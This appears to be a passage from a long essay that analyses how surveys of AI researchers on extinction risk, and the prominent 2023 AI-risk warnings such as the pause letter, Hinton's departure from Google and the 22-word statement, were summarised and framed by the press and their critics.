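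The survey reached a much larger audience through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Harris, already well known from the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*, shared a video of the talk on 13 April 2023 and urged his followers to spread it widely. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticized the talk in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She counted three mentions of the survey, in which half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" saw a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction.

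More than 700 people took part in the survey, but most of them never saw the question about losing control. A listener would reasonably have pictured 350 worried experts, when 81 had given that answer. The retelling also left out the phrase about disempowerment. A person who expects machines to take over all important decisions but leave people alive and comfortable could still have answered 50 percent to the original question.

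Harris also cited the survey on his podcast, in an NBC interview and in a New York Times op-ed that he and Raskin wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the finding in TIME as a statement about "half of AI researchers". That phrase leaves out that the finding covered only researchers who replied to the survey. More than four in five of those invited did not reply, and AI Impacts had invited authors from only two conferences.

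The shortest version appeared in the Twitter thread that Harris wrote to promote the talk: "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". He illustrated it with a picture of a crashed airplane. Readers couldn't tell who the 50 percent were, and the tweet turned an outcome that included disempowerment into everyone dying. The picture also made the number seem like an engineer's estimate. Engineers who warn that an airplane may crash have usually inspected it and know how similar ones have failed, whereas the researchers in the survey were guessing about machines that nobody had built.

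An accurate version would have said that half of the 162 researchers who answered one question in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would lose control of AI and that the result would be extinction or something nearly as bad. That is still alarming, but it is much too long for a slide. Just adding "who answered" to the popular version would have fixed its worst fault.

### Were 81 people too few?

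Weiss-Blatt called the slogan false and asked the New York Times and TIME to print corrections. One of her main objections was the small number of answers. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that only 81 people put the probability at 10 percent or higher. Weiss-Blatt thought it a stretch to present them as half of a profession with hundreds of thousands of members.

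AI Impacts had more questions than one person would sit through, so it gave each question to a random subset of people. Most of those who didn't answer the question about losing control had never seen it, so dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited, which gives about 4 percent, understates the response rate. Grace explained this in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics that deals mainly with the 2023 survey. In the 2023 survey, 96 percent of the people who saw a typical question answered it, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it.

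Random assignment also makes it possible to calculate how far chance could have shifted the result. For a share of one half among 162 answers, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points either way. If all 738 respondents had answered the question, the share giving at least 10 percent would probably have been between 42 and 58 percent. The size of the whole profession hardly affects this margin, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. What matters is whether the 738 resembled the researchers who did not reply, and the formula can't show that.

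The "half" figure also rests on larger groups than those 81 people. The 48 percent in Grace's first report came from the older question about extremely bad outcomes, which 559 people answered, so roughly 270 of them gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In 2023, 661 people answered the question about losing control, and 51 percent of them gave at least 10 percent. The objection about sample size was reasonable in April 2023, but it no longer holds after the larger survey.

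Weiss-Blatt also wrote that it was no coincidence that the survey had never passed peer review. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had already published the 2016 survey, has since published the results of the next two, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025).

### Four questions, a dozen figures

The 2023 survey gave journalists far more figures to choose from. These are the results for the general question, which nearly everyone answered, and for the three versions of the question about extinction:

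| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

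A writer can accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, that researchers put it at 16 percent on average, or that between 38 and 51 percent of them see at least a one-in-ten chance. Some very high answers pull the mean up to 16.2 percent. That is close to one in six, the odds of dying in a round of Russian roulette, which makes it easier to dramatize than the median of one in 20 for the same question.

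The median estimate of the chance that humanity is destroyed through losing control of AI was 10 percent, twice the median for AI advances destroying humanity in any way, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Grace noticed the same oddity in 2022 and called it weird. Different people answered the two questions, and most people choose round numbers such as 5 or 10. The median is 5 if 47 percent of a group say 10 or more, and 10 if 51 percent do. A difference of four percentage points, which could be chance, was enough to double the median.

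Chance may not fully explain the difference, since the control question had the higher median in both years. Naming a specific way something could happen can make it seem more likely, because people find it easier to picture.

The difference between the first row and the others is harder to attribute to chance, because nearly everyone answered both the general question and one of the three about extinction. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction, especially once respondents have assumed that the machines exist. But the mean was 9 percent on the general question and between 14 and 19 percent on the others. This is probably because the general question made people divide 100 percent among five outcomes, three of them good or neutral, while the extinction questions gave them no other outcomes to weigh.

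It also produced the only clear fall over time. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance dropped from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, and the mean dropped from 14 percent to 9 percent. A reader of the news might have expected a rise, since 2023 was a year of rapid AI progress and well-publicized warnings. AI Impacts invited researchers from more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two.

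Even the choice between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" affects the result, because so many people answered exactly 10% and the second phrase excludes them. Grace and colleagues write "at least" in their abstract and "greater than" when they report the extinction questions. AI Impacts also wrote "over 10%" in a post on X that DailyAI reproduced in January 2024. The post was otherwise restrained, giving the range as a third to a half and mentioning that there were four questions.

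Other writers simplified much more. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances* reported that, according to over 1,500 researchers, superhuman AI had a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction. The number 1,500 probably comes from the 58 percent who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more. If so, the article reported a range of guesses as a single figure, attributing a 5 percent estimate even to people who had answered 20 or 50 percent. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize it more than it does, 22 percent were content with the current level and 8 percent wanted less.

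A reporter could have written a reassuring story from the same data. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68 percent of respondents, and 55 percent told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Another reporter could have led with deepfakes and other false information, which 86 percent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Many of the same researchers would fit both of these stories and the one about extinction, since almost half of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

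### The researchers who did not reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey did not respond. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results are skewed. This is called non-response bias, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

Differences in who replies could change the result considerably. Suppose a survey invites 300 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 10 percent or more and 200 put it lower. If a fifth of the first group and a tenth of the second reply, the survey gets 20 answers from each. Half of the respondents then see at least a 10 percent chance, although only a third of the people invited do. The phrase "half of AI researchers" would substantially overstate the share even if every reply was honest and every calculation correct.

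Grace argues that the extinction questions did not strongly affect who responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part because of those questions. The survey did not mention extinction until the third page, and only about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. The response rate was also fairly normal. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is about 10 percent.

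Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose the highest answer, that it was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5 percent. People worried about AI may well be over-represented in the survey, but the median doesn't depend on them.

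Sceptics may also choose not to take the survey, and at least one prominent researcher did decline. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and decided not to take part. In 2024, Grace tried to find out how common this is by giving people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10 percent of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions.

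Suppose that 10 percent of non-respondents did stay away on principle, that all of them would have answered below 5 percent, and that the other non-respondents resemble those who replied. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 replied and 85 didn't, so eight or nine stayed away on principle. Counting them would lower a share of 50 percent to about 46 percent, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to 53 percent. The median wouldn't change. Opinion would have to affect participation much more strongly than this to overturn the result. Nobody has shown that it does, but twelve explanations and an informal poll aren't enough to rule it out.

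Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work, and that she suspected surveys like this attract more junior people. AI Impacts did find that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely as average to take part. But their opinions were similar, with 59 percent of them giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, against 58 percent of all respondents. Experience made more of a difference. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48 percent, so their median estimate was below 5 percent.

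Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well give different answers, since many in that field think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Whether they belong in the sample depends on what a reader wants to know. People who build machine learning systems know how the technology works, but how societies adopt it and lose control of it is partly a question for other disciplines.

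There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Grace found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and that those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to reply, and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so their lower response rate could not have shifted the results much.

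A survey without such precautions can produce a much higher estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question about AI advances for the audience of a public event on existential risk at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried about the risk already. Part of the gap may also exist because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

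### What the researchers thought they were answering

Some critics object more to the questions than to the sample. Dietterich said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He thinks almost any answer to such a question can support an alarming conclusion. The assumption makes the result of the general question conditional, which headlines rarely mention, but that question produced the lowest estimates in the survey. The three extinction questions produced higher estimates without the assumption.

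Weiss-Blatt complained that the 2022 questions had no time limit. The next year, AI Impacts tested whether this mattered by adding a version with a 100-year limit. With the limit, the median stayed at 5 percent and the mean fell only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent, so most respondents who expected a catastrophe seem to have expected it within a century.

Her complaint that "disempowerment" is vague is harder to answer. Grace chose the wording to include situations that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Grace accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers often tell her that they worry more about other things. She concedes that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. That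 criticism applies to nearly every popular version of the finding, especially "EVERYONE DIES".

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey in 2023 and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The omission was partly deliberate, because a survey that described one mechanism would miss people who worried about another. But two researchers who both answered 10 percent may have had entirely different scenarios in mind.

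Wording also has large effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. That experts' estimates can move so far on a subject close to their own work suggests that their estimates of extinction aren't very stable either.

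The most extreme example comes from Karger and colleagues, who showed one group of people the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. Perhaps many people say 5 percent when they only mean "very unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone rounding a tiny percentage to a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Her argument gives reasons why the median is unlikely to be a mistake in writing down the number, but it doesn't show which format best captures what people believe.

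Critics also suspect AI Impacts itself. Weiss-Blatt listed funders with ties to effective altruism and noted that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute handled the organization's finances. She quoted Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity (!!)". Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents. In 2022 she sent invitations under different logos, including the institute's, and response rates barely changed. Funding is a good reason to examine how the team chose its questions. But the wording and the anonymized answers are public, and critics who have gone through them have found ambiguous phrases and misleading summaries rather than invented results. Scientific American went further than its evidence when it stated in a headline that the survey exaggerates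 the risk. In the line below, it said only that the survey "may have been biased".

### From survey result to p(doom)

Grace connected the survey to p(doom) before most journalists had heard of the term. In her August 2022 post, she introduced the two new extinction questions with the words "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The label was convenient for her readers, many of whom already used the term, but it made the median answers of two groups look like one person's belief.

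*The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4 percent as the risk of extinction within 100 years, although the question also covered disempowerment, and follows it with a list of well-known people's p(doom)s. Survey respondents answered a question with fixed wording and a set time frame, while the people on the list mostly chose their own definition of doom. One famous person's p(doom) can't show what the profession thinks, and comparing it with the survey mean can't show whether it is right.

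Critics sometimes conflate the survey result with p(doom) too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said it was not a statistic because nobody had measured anything. She supported this by quoting a warning from the 2023 survey paper that its respondents did not seem to be accurate forecasters. She is right that neither number is based on data about past extinctions. But AI Impacts did measure what several thousand researchers were prepared to say, and others can check that measurement for errors by repeating the question with a different sample or wording.

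Grace and colleagues write that the respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Grace defends the survey mainly as an answer to people who used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the right share is 38 or 51 percent. But using 5 or 16 percent as the actual probability of a catastrophe would require accurate estimates, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents did the careful analysis needed to produce them.

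*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023. Language models learn from text that may well include the surveys, the articles about them and many people's p(doom)s. The models' 10 percent estimate could partly reflect those numbers, so it adds little independent evidence about the risk.

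## The public warnings of 2023 and how the press framed them

In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in AI began to warn the public under their own names, unlike the researchers who had answered AI Impacts' surveys anonymously. An open letter, a magazine article, a resignation and a one-sentence statement came within ten weeks, and in June TIME ran a cover about the end of humanity. People who retold these warnings often left out the conditions and qualifiers, and even those who shared the worry left out some of them.

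### The pause letter and the call to shut it all down

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, which the press reported a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and of an out-of-control race between laboratories. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said it wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research. Its staff had written the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

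Fortune (2023) opened its report with two of those other signatories, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Famous names drew attention to the letter, but readers could learn little from them about what the signatories believed. More than 50,000 people eventually signed. For an article in Communications of the ACM, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who studied at MIT, questioned 37 experts who had signed. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and extinction wasn't their main concern. All 37 thought that companies were releasing powerful systems too fast, and they raised concerns about convincing falsehoods, lost jobs and the power of a few large firms.

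Thirty-seven people are not enough to establish how common those views were among 50,000, but their views do show that a signature was weak evidence of a fear of extinction. The letter also leaked early, and the institute found that people had maliciously added a few false signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his alternative, under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely ..." was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track every specialized chip sold and be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

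In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) described how the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter at a briefing asked about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone would die soon. Krueger thought the worry was reasonable, but his account of the question leaves out Yudkowsky's condition that someone first builds a superhuman AI in something like present circumstances.

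Other readers accused Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes. Two days after publication he replied that he had asked allied countries to "run some risk of nuclear exchange", meaning that a nuclear power might retaliate if they bombed its data centre. The article supports his account, but in it he also ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear war, so a reporter could fairly have written that he would risk one. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of the "half of AI researchers" slogan, went further in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Apparently referring to Yudkowsky's article, she listed "nuclear exchange between nations" among the suggestions of AI "doomsayers", as if he wanted one rather than accepted the risk of one.

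### The godfather leaves Google

On 1 May Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton's immediate concern was a flood of false photos, videos and text that would leave people unable to tell what was true. He also worried about AI's effect on jobs. In the longer term, he feared that AI systems could threaten humanity as people let them write and run their own code. Metz wrote that many other experts, including some of Hinton's students and colleagues, considered this last threat hypothetical.

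According to Metz, Hinton said that "a part of him" regretted his life's work. Fortune's article the same day and International Business Times' *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google* both left out "a part of him" and reported that he regretted it. His departure could also look like a protest against Google, although, as *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* noted, he soon tweeted that the company had acted responsibly.

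Hinton's most widely repeated remark was that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", which is a worry about people misusing AI. Four weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) used the remark to explain his views in a story about extinction, where a reader might well have taken it as a warning about machines escaping control.

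The headline on Metz's story called Hinton "The Godfather of A.I." For years he had been called the godfather of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks. When the Daily Telegraph used that title in a profile, he admitted to feeling "slightly embarrassed", the University of Toronto reported. At the time he was cheerful about automation and thought the problem was how people shared its benefits. The newer title covers a much larger field, and Hinton recalled in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that for a long time most people in AI thought neural networks were hopeless.

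The name "Godfather" lends Hinton authority as someone who understands the technology. He does understand it, but much of the risk depends on what governments and companies do, which is outside his field. The name also casts him as an inventor who has turned against his own invention, and people tend to trust a witness who seems to have nothing to gain. Dropping "a part of him" strengthens that impression. Hinton himself encouraged the comparison with the atomic bomb, telling Metz that he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous.

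Journalists often call Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the godfathers of AI. LeCun thinks the risk of extinction is negligible, so a headline could just as accurately have said that a godfather of AI dismissed it. In November 2023 Luba Kassova asked in the Guardian where all the "godmothers" of AI were, and argued that the media weren't hearing women's voices.

Hinton is less certain about the future than the label "prophet" suggests. In the Nobel interview he said that anyone who is sure AI will take over is crazy, and so is anyone who is sure it will all be fine. He also called the short-term risks "very important and very urgent".

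### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared for their careers if they discussed it.

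Kevin Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the statement. Bengio was among them, and so were Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter. Musk and Wozniak, who had signed that letter, did not sign the statement, and neither did LeCun or the rest of Meta's leadership. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stated that the organizers had confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. They thus avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

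The statement was short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also wanted to correct the belief that only a handful of "doomers" were worried, and called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. A preamble explained that people found it hard to raise the most severe risks. It was more than twice as long as the statement itself, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in public discussion.

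To get so many signatures, the organizers left out how likely extinction was, how it might happen and what anyone should do about it. Bengio has put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent and Hendrycks has put his p(doom) above 80 percent, and both could sign. Bengio had helped with the pause letter, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticized it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, but they could both sign this statement. Readers could learn from it that many experts took the risk seriously, but not whether those experts agreed about anything else.

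David Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the statement's vagueness especially attracted company leaders, because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options. The two sets of signatures fit his suspicion, since few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, which made a specific demand. They also fit a more innocent explanation, that the executives thought the risk was real but a six-month pause was a bad idea. Hendrycks told Fortune that he hoped the statement would inspire people to think about policies.

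The sentence contained no probability, mechanism or policy for journalists to report, so they focused on its references to pandemics and nuclear war. It compares AI risk with these only as a priority. A city council can make flood defences a priority alongside fire prevention without believing that floods and fires are equally likely or equally destructive. But Fortune's news story said the signatories were warning of threats to humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Engadget made the same claim in its headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and Roose wrote of a societal risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war.

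The center itself made this change in its press release, which was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The organizers had persuaded hundreds of people to sign a careful sentence about priorities, then advertised it as a claim about the size of the risk. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely, but worth some effort to prevent, could have signed the sentence without agreeing with the headline.

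Later campaigners kept the format of a single sentence with a list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which had written a long letter in 2023, released one in October 2025 with well-known and varied signatories. Unlike the 2023 statement, it named a policy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares opened their 2025 book with the original 22 words, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It). The wording has also become stronger. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) no longer placed extinction alongside other risks, arguing that efforts to deal with them would be meaningless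 if humanity died out.

### "The End of Humanity"

TIME's issue of 12 June 2023 had "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I glowing inside the last word, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* collected angry and mocking replies from Twitter, including one that called the cover "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous", though a handful of tweets is weak evidence of what most readers thought.

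TheWrap's article mentioned the question on the cover, but its headline turned the question into a declaration. Weiss-Blatt opened her Freethink article with the cover and left the question out. It was reasonable to complain that few people would remember the question because it was in small print, but critics who omitted it made people even less likely to remember it.

Inside the magazine, Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, gave some of the detail missing from his center's statement. He imagined a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, finds that it does this better than the staff, and then gives it full control of the inbox. Humanity could lose its dominance through many such handovers of control, without a robot uprising. This gradual process would have been hard to draw on a cover, and a reader who saw only the cover would probably have imagined something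 more sudden.

### Four frames for the same warnings

In Robert Entman's account, a full frame has a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Yudkowsky's TIME article has all four. He argues that superhuman AI will kill everyone, that laboratories are racing ahead of their own understanding, that this is "an undignified way for Earth to die", and that governments must shut it all down. This frame of approaching catastrophe also has a commercial advantage. Steve Rose of the Guardian tweeted in 2023 that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as the one on best cases. The 22-word statement offers only a problem and the outline of a remedy, so writers could supply their own cause and moral judgment, and many chose ones that its signatories would have rejected.

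Some critics saw the warnings as a distraction from present harms. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American that August, contrasting the real harm AI does with hype about the end of humanity. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported that when the statement came out, Bender tweeted that people should "make like Scooby-Doo" and unmask the "AI bros" who shout about monsters to hide their own practices.

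The distraction frame did not always fit the people it was used against. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton by urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. But Hinton had told Metz that his immediate concern was false information, which was already a problem. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage as harms that deserved work, and denied that anyone had to choose between addressing them and addressing extinction risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in TIME that addressing current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether extinction stories make readers care less about present harms.

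The Los Angeles Times presented the statement partly as company self-interest. The words "is it a marketing ploy" appear in the story's web address, though not in its headline. The story quoted the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves as marketing for someone in Altman's position. It also cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether it was linked to executives' calls for regulation. The paper added that social media companies had also asked for rules, and then took part when legislators wrote them. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be "more of the same hype".

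This frame offers a plausible motive for chief executives, though a selfish executive could still be right about the danger. The frame explains much less about Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, or about the professors studying climate and pandemics who signed and had no AI product to sell. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who also signed, whether he risked drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago, he still hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

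In July 2023 the Washington Post asked how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". It traced the fear to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who found it closer to religion than research. Weiss-Blatt developed this framing of extinction risk as the belief of a subculture. She argued that reporters who quote warnings about AI rarely mention the rationalists and effective altruists behind many of them, or the billionaires who fund both movements. She proposed asking who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She cited a boast by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

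Weiss-Blatt's questions are good. The Los Angeles Times had asked the Center for AI Safety the last one, about funding, and did not immediately get an answer. But tracing an idea to a small community doesn't refute it, and not everyone picked up the worry there. According to Metz, Hinton changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more text and he came to think the systems were overtaking human intelligence in some ways.

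Critics using different frames also contradicted each other about the overall effect of extinction talk. Nature's editors thought that it weakened the case for regulation, whereas Weiss-Blatt complained that it had led to "stringent AI bills" around the world. A few well-known articles can't show how often journalists used each frame, which would require counts of news coverage.

### Huw Price's answer to Nature

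Within a month of the Nature editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly had written a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). It accused the journal of "a serious failure of judgement" for not considering the consequences of being wrong. Price (2024) set out the argument at length in *Big bang, low bar*. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

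The two sides therefore don't carry equal burdens of proof. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that hospital emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing a danger from AI could lead to eight billion deaths, someone who wants to dismiss the danger needs a far stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it.

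Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there put it at about one in 100. Price concludes that organizations should listen to experts most carefully when the message is unwelcome, and should ignore attacks on the experts' motives unless those attacks bear on the advice's credibility.

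NASA at least had people whose job was to judge the warning. Price argues that no institution yet had that job for AI, so the responsibility fell on influential voices, including Nature, the world's leading scientific journal. In his view, Nature could not have had the expertise to dismiss researchers such as Russell with confidence, yet it called their concerns "fearmongering narratives". He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, because sensible regulation has to cover both and decisions made now may limit later choices.

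To show how low the bar should be, he turns to commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the rate is

3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

which he rounds to one in 10 million. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. By that standard even LeCun's estimate doesn't settle the matter. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, and a risk just under that ceiling would be almost a thousand times Price's limit.

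Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI risk. He replies that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must decide have to work with rough expert judgments. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a big enough disaster justifies action at any probability, anyone can block anything by imagining one. Price accepts that this is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply here, because experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny.

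Price successfully rebuts the demand in Nature's headline. An editor who wants people to stop talking about a possible extinction needs some reason to think it extremely unlikely, and complaining about fearmongering doesn't provide one. His answer to Pascal's mugging is weaker, because it relies on p(doom)s and survey answers whose reliability is disputed. If those figures are mostly guesses, they can justify investigating the risk, but they don't help much in deciding how much money and attention to take from other problems. Many other speculative disasters would also meet a threshold of one in 10 million.

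Price also leaves Nature's objections to the effects of doomsday talk largely unanswered. He treats the passage about technology firms as an attack on scientists' motives, but extinction talk could help those firms even if every scientist were sincere. Nature also claimed that such talk fuels an arms race. If so, public warnings could make a catastrophe more likely, and Price's own "big bang, low bar" principle would require taking that possibility seriously. Nature's editors could fully accept the principle and still argue that the warnings of 2023 were a bad way to act on it.

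## METR's time-horizon chart and the AI 2027 scenario

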